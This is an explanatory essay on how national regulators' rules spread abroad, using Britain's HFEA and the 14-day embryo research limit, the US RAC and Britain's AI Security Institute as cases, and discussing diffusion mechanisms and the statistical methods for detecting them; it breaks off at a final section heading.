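# Can an early national regulator of a frontier technology set norms that other countries adopt?

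## Early regulators and the ways a rule crosses borders

An early regulator is a national body that sets rules for a technology before most other countries have any. Other countries sometimes use its rules as the starting point for their own. The question of whether such a body can set standards that others adopt is familiar in the regulation of medicine and biology. It now arises for artificial intelligence because several governments have created institutes to test the most advanced systems.

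Britain's rules on human embryos have spread unevenly. In 1990 Parliament barred anyone from keeping a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak (the first visible trace of the body's future axis) if that comes earlier. Many countries have since adopted the same limit. In 2015 Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF for women who would otherwise pass on a serious disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The treatment uses healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, and hardly any other country permits it. One regulator oversees both the limit and the treatment, so its reputation alone cannot explain why other countries adopted the limit but not the treatment.

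### What three kinds of body can compel

That regulator is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which Parliament created by an Act of 1990. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023) the HFEA described the Act as the first law of its kind in the world. Anyone who provides IVF, stores embryos or uses them in research needs an HFEA licence and, according to the government's page on the *Human fertilisation and embryology licence*, a separate one for each premises. The HFEA must inspect licensed premises at least once every two years. It can add conditions to a licence, suspend it immediately or revoke it. Under section 41 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, a person who does something that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit, faces up to ten years in prison.

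These powers are strong but limited. The HFEA cannot fine clinics, and it must have, or suspect it has, grounds to revoke a licence before it can suspend the licence or impose a condition on it. It also cannot stop clinics from selling unproven extras alongside IVF.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in the United States, by contrast, advised the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency and a major funder. It gave advice on experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources, and later reviewed gene therapy trials too. NIH rules published in the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, gave the committee 25 members. At least 14 had to be scientific experts, and at least six had to know about such matters as law, professional conduct, public attitudes or public health.

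The committee gave advice, which NIH could back with its control of funding. An institution that took NIH funds for recombinant DNA research had to follow the NIH Guidelines in all its research of that kind, whoever paid for it. If it did not, NIH could cut or end the funding, or require the institution to get its projects approved in advance. NIH (2002) sent out a reminder that the duty covered privately funded projects too. NIH could only encourage companies and institutions that did not receive such funds to comply. Legal authority over gene therapy trials belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. NIH acknowledged this in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), when it proposed that the RAC stop approving individual trials but continue to discuss the novel ones in public.

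Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, has no licences or grants to withhold from companies. The government founded it in November 2023 to test advanced AI systems, research safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It set out these functions in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which also stated that AISI would not decide government regulation, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

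Three years later AISI's legal position had not changed. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". The institute depends on developers' cooperation, which the MPs noted does not guarantee access to a model before release, news of an incident, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, likewise stress that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Geography adds to the difficulty, because the clinics the HFEA regulates are in Britain, whereas firms with headquarters in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models.

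The comparison with the HFEA and the RAC is therefore only partial, because AISI has no binding rule that another parliament could copy. Other governments can adopt its testing methods and findings, or set up similar institutes. AISI could still influence them, because people can follow a standard that is not law.

### Norms, and three levels of adoption

A norm is a shared standard of what may be done. It may be written in a statute or official guidelines, or it may exist only in what people in a field do and expect of one another. Another country can adopt a norm in three ways. A ministry or national ethics commission may cite the foreign rule in a report. A parliament or agency may write it into law or guidelines. Scientists and companies may follow it in practice, whether or not they are formally required to.

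Citations of a foreign rule, laws that adopt it, and compliance in practice are best counted separately, because one can occur without another. A citation shows only that someone read the rule, and a commission can cite a foreign rule in order to reject it. A country where no laboratory does the work in question gives up little by writing a limit into law, so a long list of statutes may reveal little about conduct. A survey of laboratories alone, however, would miss those laws. A biotechnology company that took no NIH money but followed the NIH Guidelines anyway, as NIH encouraged it to, had adopted the norm without any legal duty, and a count of statutes would miss it.

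### Four routes

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice changes the likelihood that others make the same choice. The definition excludes governments that independently reach the same answer because they face the same problem. *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) identifies four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. The paper explains the spread of liberal economic and political policies, but the same mechanisms also apply to local policies. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found all four in the spread of antismoking policies, such as restaurant smoking bans, among the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

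Learning means copying what worked. A city council sees that restaurants in another city kept their customers after a ban, and passes one itself. Learning takes time because the rule has to be in force somewhere else long enough to show results.

In emulation, a government copies another that it respects. For example, a small city bans smoking because a big city nearby has done so and a ban now seems proper for a modern city. The council has not looked at any results and might not change its mind if it did.

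Under competition, governments match their rivals' rules, which can push standards down or up. A town council may hold back from a smoking ban because it fears that smokers will drive to the next town for dinner, or it may adopt one because families have started going to the smoke-free restaurants there.

Under coercion, a government adopts a rule because of outside pressure or conditions. For example, a state government may overrule a local council, or withhold money until the council gives in. Between countries, the pressure is more often a condition on aid, loans or trade than an order.

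Emulation helps to explain how independent regulatory agencies, which make decisions at some distance from ministers, have themselves spread. Western Europe had only a few in the early 1980s and a great many by the end of the century. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) tests three explanations for this growth across seven fields of regulation, from telecommunications to food safety, in seventeen countries from about 1950 to 2002, and finds support for all three. Governments created agencies partly to solve problems of their own, such as reassuring investors in newly privatised utilities that the next minister would not change the rules. Pressure from the European Union also mattered. A 1997 directive did not require every state to set up an independent agency, but it obliged any state that kept significant ownership or control of a telephone company to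 separate the owner from the regulator. In 1999 eight of the fifteen member states still held a majority of the shares in their telephone companies. Governments were also influenced by one another's choices, and here the symbolic value of an independent regulator mattered more than what it did.

A government can copy the outward form of another country's early regulator to appear respectable, without importing its expertise or powers. A new agency abroad is therefore evidence that an institutional model has spread, but weaker evidence that the standards behind it have.

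The routes open to an early regulator also depend on what its country controls. The HFEA has no authority over laboratories in other countries and funds no research there, so its rules can spread only if foreign governments learn from them or emulate them. A funder like NIH can attach conditions to its grants. A country with a large market can require foreign firms to follow its rules in order to sell there, and those firms may then find it convenient to follow the same rules everywhere. A rule may spread by several of these routes at once, and the mix can change as more countries adopt it.

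### Why a government goes first, and what it costs

None of the four routes explains very well why the first country adopts a rule, because that country has no earlier result to learn from and no respected example to emulate. Political scientists have therefore proposed four motives that would lead a government to act before evidence is available.

The simplest reason a government adopts another country's rule is normative, meaning it believes in the policy. It usually has something similar in place already, so the change is small. Established democracies ratify human rights treaties sooner than other states for much the same reason.

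Governments also act early to improve their reputations. The Netherlands, the first country to open marriage to same-sex couples, expected international recognition for it. Colombia adopted a national plan on business and human rights in 2015, early by world standards, while it was trying to repair its human rights record and join the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. A country's reputation for leadership can last for decades after it stops leading.

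A third motive is competition. As a route of diffusion, competition means reacting to what rivals have done. A pioneer tries to influence what rivals will do, so that the version of the policy that spreads is the one its own firms and officials already work under. The Nordic governments, for example, agreed on carbon taxes among themselves and then promoted them through international organisations. The strategy makes some sense, because later adopters often take over the definitions and framing of earlier ones.

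The remaining motive is to bind future governments. A government that expects to lose office, or is emerging from a civil conflict, may legislate quickly for this reason. In 2017, shortly before an election they expected to lose, France's Socialists passed a law requiring large companies to check for human rights abuses connected with their business.

A government can have several of these motives at once, and it is hard to prove which one moved it, since public documents rarely record the less flattering ones. Money and expertise make it easier to go first, although researchers disagree about whether they predict which governments will. Britain's founding paper for AISI mentions at least two of the four motives fairly openly. The government wanted the UK to become a global hub for safety research, which concerns reputation, and wanted the institute to lay foundations for international governance,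 which is an attempt to shape what comes later.

The first country to regulate a technology has no other country's experience to draw on. Its firms and laboratories pay to comply while their competitors abroad do not, and opponents at home can point to every neighbouring country that manages without the rule.

A risk of this kind is central to Britain's debate over an AI law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that such a law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He was arguing against legislation, and earlier events weaken his forecast a little. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days.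 Britain had no AI law at the time, so going without one had not made its access secure, though passing one might have made matters worse.

Early laws also become outdated. Parliament has updated the 1990 Act only once, in 2008. By 2023 the HFEA was asking for the power to fine and for authority over online services that sell fertility care without running a licensed clinic, which hardly existed in 1990. A country that legislates thirty years later can include such powers from the start.

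### From a national rule to a foreign norm

These pieces form a chain. A body makes a rule, and people at home accept the rule or at least the body's right to make it, which is what legitimacy means. The rule then reaches other countries by one or more of the four routes, and they adopt it at one or more of the three levels. Each country then keeps the rule or abandons it.

The chain can break at any link, and it broke in different places for the bodies described above. Mitochondrial donation became lawful in Britain but spread little beyond it. AISI lacks the first link, at least in its strict form, because it makes no rules, so any norm that starts there has to start as a practice. The RAC's difficulty came at the last link. NIH (2019) concluded that its own review of individual gene therapy protocols duplicated the work of the FDA and of local committees, and ended it. NIH also renamed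 the committee and steered it back towards being a public forum on new biotechnologies. The NIH Guidelines stayed in force, so a rule can outlast the arrangement that first gave it authority. The links can also occur out of order, since a foreign government may copy a rule while the country that wrote it is still arguing about whether to keep it.

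## Telling influence from coincidence

When two countries have the same rule, the later one may have copied the earlier one or reached the same answer independently. Policy diffusion, by any of its four routes, requires that the first government's choice made the second's more likely. The similarity of the two laws and the order in which they passed cannot establish that.

Countries' rules can match without one having influenced another. The countries may have faced the same event. Western European governments that privatised their utilities all had investors to reassure, and each could have set up an independent regulator for that reason without looking abroad. Countries may also have drawn on the same earlier source. According to *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026), Utah's and West Virginia's guidance for schools on AI both share text with a template from TeachAI, an education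 initiative, so a match between the two need not mean that either state read the other's. Scholars dispute where the 14-day limit on embryo research came from, so countries that share the limit with Britain may not have taken it from Britain. A third party may also have pressed countries to adopt the same rule, as the European Union did with its 1997 telecoms directive.

Political scientists call this Galton's problem. At an anthropology meeting in 1889, the statistician Francis Galton objected to a comparison of customs across societies, arguing that if all the customs descended from a single model, the many societies amounted to one observation. Gilardi (2012) recounts this in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* and adds that the problem affects almost any comparison of national policies. Galton worried about mistaking copying for independent agreement, but when judging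 an early regulator's influence, the danger is usually the reverse.

Growing similarity is therefore weak evidence of influence. Unemployment benefits in OECD countries, measured as a share of previous pay, became much more alike between 1980 and 2000, with the standard deviation falling from 19.1 to 12.8 percentage points. Governments may have copied each other, or each may have responded separately to the same pressures. The same caution applies to AI policy. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) found that privacy, transparency and trust appear consistently in national AI strategies. Many governments also publish similar registers of the AI systems they use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) gives diffusion as one possible reason, but also suggests that officials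 faced similar administrative problems and had few categories for describing AI systems.

Influence can also occur without similarity. *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion* (Starke, 2013) points out that a government may study a foreign rule, decide that it failed and do the opposite. A count of matching laws would miss this influence.

### Evidence from dates, documents and people

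Order in time is the easiest thing to check, because a rule cannot have influenced a law that came before it. The dates to compare are when each government began work on its law, since countries do not always finish in the order they started. Timing can also rule out a third party as the cause. When Chile's privatised pensions spread through Latin America, many people suspected the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund of imposing them. The political scientist Kurt Weyland found that in most of the countries he examined, these organisations backed the reform only after it was under way. However, coming first does not prove that a country had any influence.

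Borrowed wording is stronger evidence of influence, especially when the borrower also copies mistakes. Venezuela once copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens, including a reference to the Mexican constitution and the entry for Venezuela itself. Such cases are rare, and shared wording does not always show who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* counts the runs of five, eight and ten words that pairs of documents have in common, but the counts are the same whichever document came first. To work out who copied whom, a researcher needs the documents' dates and has to rule out the possibility that both used a common template.

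Citations in official papers show the direction of any influence. A committee report that discusses the British Act proves that the committee knew of it. But officials may cite a foreign law to justify a decision they had already made, and others leave out their sources because they want the credit. What they borrow from the foreign law is often more informative than whether they cite it. When American states looked to European environmental law, legislators in Washington State knew it well and borrowed its concepts, which suggests learning. Policymakers in California wanted to lead the United States by following Europe and paid less attention to the details, which is closer to emulation.

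Contact between officials can help show that one country influenced another. In Bolivia the finance ministry's budget director, Helga Salinas, heard the architect of Chile's pension reform, José Piñera, speak at a business conference and talked with him over lunch. She later described the meeting as the start of Bolivia's own privatisation. Few cases are this clear. Officials in Brazil and Costa Rica also studied the Chilean model, but their governments chose something less radical, so contact does not always lead a country to adopt the same rule. Critics of this kind of research add that it can show that one country studied another without showing why. Australia may have studied British administrative reforms because of colonial history, trade or rivalry, and the meetings and memos would look much the same in each case.

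A more systematic test compares countries by their exposure to the pioneer. If the pioneer's influence spreads a rule, the most exposed countries should adopt it sooner than otherwise similar countries. *Diffusion of Regulatory Impact Analysis Among OECD and EU Member States* (De Francesco, 2012) applied this test to the practice of estimating a regulation's economic effects before making it. The United States began the practice in 1971. By the mid-1990s nine of the 38 countries in the study had adopted it, and by the end of 2006 all but three had.

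The evidence favours an intermediary that promoted the practice over direct copying of America, which invented it, even though America looks like a very successful pioneer on the dates alone. Countries whose officials had spent more years in expert networks run by the OECD and the EU were significantly more likely to adopt the practice, but countries with more American investment were not. Being close to earlier adopters also seemed to matter a great deal, but the estimated effect fell by about three quarters and lost statistical significance when De Francesco added the networks to the analysis. These results are uncertain because American investment is a rough measure of exposure to American ideas, and most members of the networks are European neighbours, so it is hard to separate membership from distance.

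### The yearly probability of adoption

With enough countries and years, researchers can estimate influence statistically. The usual method follows each country until it adopts the rule and asks what raised or lowered its chance of adopting in each year. A standard form of the model is:

logit p(i,t) = a(t) + b·x(i,t) + r·S(i,t−1)

- p(i,t) is the probability that country i adopts the rule in year t, given that it has not yet done so.
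- logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It keeps the probability between 0 and 1 whatever the right-hand side adds up to.
- a(t) is the baseline for year t, which is the same for all countries.
- x(i,t) stands for features of the country that might lead it to act on its own, such as its wealth or the party in power, and b is the weight of each.
- S(i,t−1) is the share of the country's peers that had adopted the rule by the end of the previous year, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
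- r measures diffusion. It is the amount by which the log odds rise as S goes from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, a country with no adopters among its peers has a 5% chance of adopting a rule in a given year, and r is 2. The odds are 5 to 95, and their logarithm is −2.94. Once half the peers have adopted, S is 0.5 and r·S is 1, so the log odds rise to −1.94, or a probability of about 12.5%. If every peer had adopted, the probability would be about 28%. At 5% a year, a country has a 40% chance of adopting within ten years, and at 12.5% a year it has a 74% chance.

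The estimate of r depends on who the researcher counts as a peer. Most studies start with neighbours. But the neighbouring Swiss cantons of Ticino and Valais hardly compete for taxpayers, because the only road between them crosses the mountains and is closed for most of the year. Gilardi and a colleague instead used the number of commuters between cantons to study tax competition.

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, compared how well several kinds of peer state predict adoption, using 602 state laws from the 1950s to 2020. They replaced the simple share S with a score from −1 to +1 for how unusual the pattern of adoption among a state's peers would be by chance. If 16 other states have a law and five of them are among a state's 15 nearest, about as many as chance would produce, the score is 0.01. If ten are, it is 0.998. Until 2000, adoption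 by nearby states was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. Since then, the best predictor has been adoption by states under the same party's control, at least where one party holds the governorship and both houses. The average state's yearly chance of adopting a law also rose, from 3% to 5%.

DellaVigna and Kim do not treat these estimates as proof that states influence one another. Neighbouring states may pass the same law because they want the same things or because the same lobbyist visited all of them.

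### How a shared shock imitates influence

A second invented example shows how badly the model can mislead. Two regions each contain many countries, and no government pays attention to another, so the true value of r is zero. A scandal at a clinic alarms voters in the northern region, and each northern country's yearly chance of legislating rises from 5% to 12.5%, while in the south it stays at 5%. After five years, about 49% of northern countries have legislated, compared with 23% in the south. In the sixth year, each remaining northern country still has a 12.5% chance of legislating.

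A researcher who does not know about the scandal sees that countries with more adopters among their peers are quicker to adopt. Fitting the model to that sixth year gives an r of nearly 4, twice the value in the first example, although no country copied another. The model could have accounted for the scandal through a(t) if it had alarmed every country equally, or through x if the researcher could measure the alarm. Shocks that are both uneven and unmeasured remain a problem, and they are common because researchers usually choose peers that are close together or alike, and such countries tend to experience the same shocks.

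Egami (2018), in *Identification of Causal Diffusion Effects Under Structural Stationarity*, cites research in which standard methods overstated the effect of peers by 300 to 700%. That research concerned people in social networks, so the figures do not apply directly to governments, but the source of error is the same. Egami proposes a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist. For example, attacks on refugees in neighbouring German counties this month cannot have caused a county's earlier attacks. If the two are still associated after the researcher controls for everything measurable, something unmeasured is affecting both. After correcting for this bias in data from 2015 and 2016, Egami found that attacks spread only to areas with a high proportion of school dropouts.

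The test is harder to use on laws. Attacks recur, so each county has a varied past to compare. But a country normally adopts a rule only once, so all the countries that have not yet adopted it have the same record.

### What Gilardi's regulators show

Gilardi's study of independent regulatory agencies illustrates what this kind of analysis can establish. It covered seventeen countries and seven fields of regulation, which gave 117 usable combinations, such as Danish food safety. Governments created an agency in 77 of them. Following each combination year by year produced 4,405 observations. Gilardi used a Weibull model, which serves much the same purpose as the equation above but assumes that the baseline changes smoothly over time. The model replaced S with the share of possible agencies that already existed the year before. It also included privatisation, the government's risk of losing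 office and EU directives.

The share of existing agencies still mattered when the model included these other causes. When 10% of the agencies in an area of regulation existed, a government had an estimated chance of about 3% of creating a new one in a given year. The chance was 11% when half existed and 33% when 90% did. The absolute figures depend on the values chosen for the other variables, but the elevenfold rise is large. Gilardi interpreted it as emulation, meaning that governments created agencies partly because having them had become normal.

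That reading goes beyond what Gilardi measured. The count gives every existing agency the same weight, whether it worked well or badly, so it cannot show learning, as he acknowledges. It also weights the first agency the same as the fiftieth, so it cannot show that any particular pioneer led the others. Gilardi counted agencies across all fields, within economic or social regulation, and within narrower groups such as utilities. The three counts rose so closely together that none was individually significant when he put them all in one model.

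A more serious weakness is that each count is nearly the same for every country in a given year and field. The study therefore compares earlier years with later ones more than exposed countries with unexposed ones. If opinion across western Europe was turning towards independent regulators for some other reason, both the count and the number of new agencies would have risen. The smooth baseline would capture some of that change but probably not all. Gilardi also suggested that a better estimate of the EU's effect would need a comparison with countries outside Europe.

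### The rules nobody copied

Gilardi's data include the 40 combinations of country and field in which the government created no agency, which is a strength. But the idea of creating such agencies spread widely, and researchers tend to study ideas that did. A rule that one country adopted and others ignored leaves few foreign documents to read and no adoption curve to explain.

Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) measured the bias. They cite a review of research on 23 American state policies, which had on average just over 29 adopters each. For comparison, they took all 43 national interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that any state may join. Twenty of these had ten members or fewer, and five had only one. The researchers then ran the same analysis on the 19 compacts with at least 20 members and on all 43.

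The effect of neighbouring states was more than twice as large among the popular compacts as in the full set. Other effects were underestimated in the popular group. The number of previous adopters, used as a rough measure of learning, had almost twice the effect in the full set, and the involvement of professional associations seemed not to matter at all until the unpopular compacts were included. Compacts differ from ordinary laws because a state joins one to cooperate with other members, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. But the errors went in both directions, so a researcher cannot correct estimates from successful cases simply by lowering them all.

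Even studies with very large datasets can leave out rules that few others adopted. DellaVigna and Kim excluded from their main model any law that ended with fewer than five adopters. For early regulators, a practical way to avoid this is to list everything a regulator pioneered and then look for adoption abroad. A study of Britain's embryo rules that started with the countries that have a 14-day limit would find plenty of adopters, but one that started with the rules Parliament made would also include mitochondrial donation.

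## Copying a rule into law: the 14-day limit on embryo research

An American advisory board first proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979. A British committee recommended the same limit in 1984, and people usually associate it with Britain. Britain's 1990 Act backed the limit with a criminal penalty and a licensing authority. Most of the other countries that took up the limit did not create such an authority.

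### The American proposal

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory dish. After the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, scientists could study living human embryos outside the body, and governments had to decide whether to let them and for how long. In the United States, the Ethics Advisory Board of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare considered the question. Its 13 members included doctors, lawyers and ethicists. The board held 11 public hearings in nine cities and received more than 2,000 documents, according to Matthews, Lowe and Iltis (2021), in *Emerging Human Embryo Research Technologies, the 14-day Rule, and the Special Status*.

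The board concluded in 1979 that embryo research was ethically acceptable, provided that nobody kept an embryo alive in the laboratory past the stage at which implantation is normally complete. Implantation, when an embryo burrows into the lining of the womb, starts about a week after fertilisation, and the board put its end at 14 days. By one estimate, about half of all embryos die naturally before then.

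The limit was also a compromise. The board's chairman, James Gaither, wanted a unanimous report, and a firm cut-off helped members with different views of the embryo sign it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who worked on the report, thought 14 days a safe choice because no laboratory of the time could keep an embryo alive for nearly that long. The federal government never turned the recommendation into law.

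### Warnock and the primitive streak

In July 1982 the British government announced a committee of inquiry into IVF and embryo research under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members took evidence from about 300 organisations and specialists and from 695 members of the public. One member, the developmental biologist Anne McLaren, taught the others the basics of embryology at their second meeting, and her advice strongly influenced the limit they chose.

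For about two weeks after fertilisation, the cells that will form the body show no visible axis. The primitive streak usually appears among them as a faint line on about day 14 or 15. Cells soon begin to move inward through it to make the three layers from which all the organs grow.

McLaren thought the streak was a good place to stop because it is easy to see under a microscope and forms before any nerve tissue, so an embryo at that stage cannot feel pain. It also marks roughly the last point at which an embryo can split into identical twins, so one could argue that before then it is not settled how many individuals there will be.

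The committee's witnesses proposed different limits. *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019) records that the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when early neural development begins. The British Medical Association preferred 14. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians suggested the end of implantation, which was the American board's criterion. Warnock later conceded that 14 "might have been a different number", though not a very different one. She cared mainly that the law set a single fixed number, because she thought a vaguer limit would gradually loosen.

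The Warnock Report, published in July 1984, proposed allowing licensed research on embryos up to the end of the 14th day after fertilisation, making research beyond that point a crime, and creating a statutory body to issue the licences. Three committee members opposed all research that destroys embryos. Four more accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but objected to creating embryos for research, which the committee therefore approved by only nine to seven.

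The two countries' committees thus chose the same limit for somewhat different reasons. Greely, in *The 14 Day Embryo Rule*, attributes the American choice mainly to implantation, and the British choice and a second American panel's 1994 choice of the same limit to the primitive streak. But Matthews and colleagues find both considerations, along with twinning, in the 1979 and 1984 reports. Either way, someone who rejects one reason for the limit can still accept it for another.

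### From the report to the Act

Parliament took six years to legislate. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council, which distributes government money for medical research, set up a voluntary licensing body that applied the committee's guidelines, including the 14-day limit. British scientists complied, so the limit was established practice before it became law.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act received royal assent on 1 November 1990, and the HFEA began licensing in August 1991. Under section 3 of the Act, no licence can authorise keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, counted from the day the process of creating the embryo began and excluding any time in storage. If a scientist fertilises an egg on 1 March, the limit is the end of 14 March, or the end of 24 March if the embryo spends ten days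 frozen. If the streak appears early, the work must stop then, but a late streak does not extend the limit.

Applying that clause takes only a calendar and a microscope, but most of the Act's other provisions require judgement. For instance, the HFEA has to decide whether each research project is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes that Parliament listed.

### Whether Britain's was the first such law

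The HFEA describes the Act as the first law of its kind in the world, but whether that is true depends on what kind of law it means. The Australian state of Victoria passed its Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act six years earlier, in November 1984. According to *The early history of IVF in Australia and its contribution*, this was the first statute to control IVF procedures. Twelve of the world's first 16 IVF babies came from Australia, so the state had reason to legislate early. A committee under the law professor Louis Waller published its first report on IVF in September 1982, two months after Britain announced the Warnock inquiry.

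The Victorian Act confined IVF to approved hospitals and practitioners, restricted who could have treatment, and required clinics and government to keep detailed records. It banned cloning but did not define the term. Bartels writes in *The Moral Costs of IVF Research* that a government-appointed committee had to approve every proposal for embryo research, and that researchers who ignored it risked up to four years in jail.

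Victoria's law took a long time to come into force. Bartels says most of its provisions took effect in August 1986. *Artificial Conception* (1988), a report by the NSW Law Reform Commission, gives 1 July 1988 as the start date for the main ones and cites Victoria's official gazette, which is the better authority. Even with the later date, Victoria was regulating IVF by statute three years before the HFEA issued its first licence.

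South Australia came even closer to the British model. Its Reproductive Technology Act of 1987 created separate licences for IVF treatment and for research, and made unlicensed work an offence. The state's health commission issued the treatment licences, and a new expert council handled research and wrote a code of practice. But the Act barred any research that might harm an embryo, so it did not need a 14-day limit.

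These were state laws, and Britain's was national, but Spain had already passed a national law on assisted reproduction in November 1988 (Law 35/1988). It forbade keeping a fertilised egg alive in the laboratory beyond the 14th day, not counting time spent frozen. Britain therefore had neither the first IVF statute nor the first statutory 14-day limit. The HFEA's claim is defensible only if it is limited to being a single national authority, at arm's length from ministers, that licenses and inspects both IVF clinics and embryo laboratories.

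### The limit in other countries

Spain's law shows that the Warnock Report could influence other countries before Parliament acted on it, and so does a New Zealand newspaper story from November 1984. The story, *Artificial insemination findings under study*, held in the National Library's archive, reported that a forthcoming Justice Department study would take the London committee's findings into account, including the 14-day limit. It doesn't show that New Zealand adopted the limit, only that officials there were reading the report within months of its publication.

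Most of the other national rules came more than a decade later. The table lists the main ones, with any evidence of where each country got the limit.

| Country | Instrument | How it states the limit | Sign of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Statute, 1988; a further one in 2007 | 14 days | Uses the word "pre-embryo", which McLaren promoted |
| Sweden | Statute, 1991; Genetic Integrity Act, 2006 | Up to and including the 14th day after fertilisation | Closest to British law in content |
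| Australia | Federal statutes, 2002 | 14 days | Own inquiries, and an earlier national guideline on implantation |
| Netherlands | Embryo Act, 2002 | 14 days | No clear sign |
| China | Ministry guidelines on stem cells, 2003 | 14 days from fertilisation or nuclear transfer | Proposals from expert groups in Beijing and Shanghai |
| Canada | Assisted Human Reproduction Act, 2004 | 14th day, leaving out suspended development | Treats frozen time as British law does |
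| Taiwan | Health department instructions, 2007 | Primitive streak only | Same marker as Warnock |
| South Korea | Bioethics and Safety Act, 2008 | Primitive streak only | Same marker as Warnock |
| Japan | Ministry guidelines on stem cells, 2010 version | 14 days | No clear sign |

Spain's vocabulary is the most distinctive of these clues. McLaren wanted scientists to call the embryo a pre-embryo until the streak forms. The scientific community never adopted the term, but Spanish law defines a pre-embryo as the group of cells that develops in the laboratory during the 14 days after fertilisation. American scientists also used the word in the 1980s, so Spain may not have taken it from London, but the word does link Spanish law to the debate that produced the limit.

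Canada's clause excluding time in the freezer closely resembles the British one. But a careful drafter might have written it without looking at British law, because an embryo frozen for a month would otherwise be over the limit when it thawed.

Sweden's rule ended up closest to Britain's, and Sweden may have copied the most from it, but the wording differs. Swedish law allows research up to and including the 14th day after fertilisation, so an embryo fertilised on 1 March would reach the limit on 15 March, a day later than in Britain. Matthews and Gallego Marquez describe the rule as part of a 2006 Act, but the text they cite is a 1991 law on research with human eggs, which would put Sweden only a year behind Britain.

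Australia's federal limit owes much to Australian sources. In 1983, before the Warnock Report appeared, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) issued guidance that allowed research on fertilised eggs only up to the stage at which implantation usually takes place. This was nearly the same limit as the American board's. Several domestic inquiries soon followed. Millbank (2017), in *Reflecting the 'Human Nature' of IVF Embryos*, describes a Senate committee that recommended in 1986 against any experiments on embryos, and argues that its report influenced the national ethical guidelines for years afterwards.

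A later Australian review, in 2005, considered embryos made by methods such as cloning, and its committee kept the ban on growing them past 14 days. By then the limit had become an Australian norm, and the *Lockhart Review recommendations and explanations* gives the strength of objection in the Australian community as the committee's reason for keeping it.

China's health and science ministries adopted the 14-day limit in their 2003 guidelines. These drew on two sets of rules drafted in 2001, one by a group of ethicists and scientists in Beijing and the other by a bioethics committee in Shanghai. Both drafts covered research on embryonic stem cells, which scientists derive from embryos about five or six days old. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* (Xue and Shang, 2022) reports a criticism that the guidelines repeated Western ethical principles without much procedure for applying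 them. The guidelines set a limit but gave few operational details and little indication of what would happen to researchers who exceeded it.

Victoria also changed its position in September 1991, a month after the HFEA began licensing. The state's standing committee approved experiments on embryos up to 14 days old (Sorensen, 1991, *Embryo experiments fuel fertility debate*). Its guidelines had previously allowed only limited experiments on embryos between 22 and 48 hours old. The timing suggests British influence, though Sorensen's report doesn't confirm it. If Britain did influence the decision, Victoria took its limit from a country that had begun regulating after it did.

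### How many countries have the limit

*National Human Embryo and Embryoid Research Policies* (Matthews and Moralí, 2020), the most cited survey on this point, covers 22 of the most research-intensive countries. Seventeen allowed research on human embryos, and 12 of those had a 14-day limit, according to a summary by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State.

The totals depend on what counts as having the limit. The 2019 survey by Matthews and Gallego Marquez, which covers 21 countries and overlaps heavily with the later one, lists each country's classification:

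- **14-day limit:** Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
- **14-day guideline only:** China, France, India, Israel and the United States.
- **Ban on embryo research:** Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey.
- **Seven-day limit:** Switzerland.
- **No limit:** Brazil.

On this coding, nine countries have the limit, or 14 if guidelines count. But the categories are loose. Japan and China both set the limit in ministry guidelines, yet Japan appears in the first group and China in the second. French law requires a licence for embryo research but does not mention a time limit, and neither do Israel's stem cell guidelines. The survey seems to count both countries as having a guideline because their scientists appear to follow international guidance.

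Seven countries set a limit in statute: Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Twelve state a limit in a national text of any kind. So between a third and two thirds of these 21 countries have the rule, depending on whether one measures law, official guidance or scientists' behaviour.

The sample also affects the result. Matthews and Gallego Marquez chose the countries by how much they spend on research, which favours places with laboratories that might do embryo research. South Africa, which has a statutory limit, is not among the 21. The surveys also do not examine whether one country copied another.

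### What other countries left out

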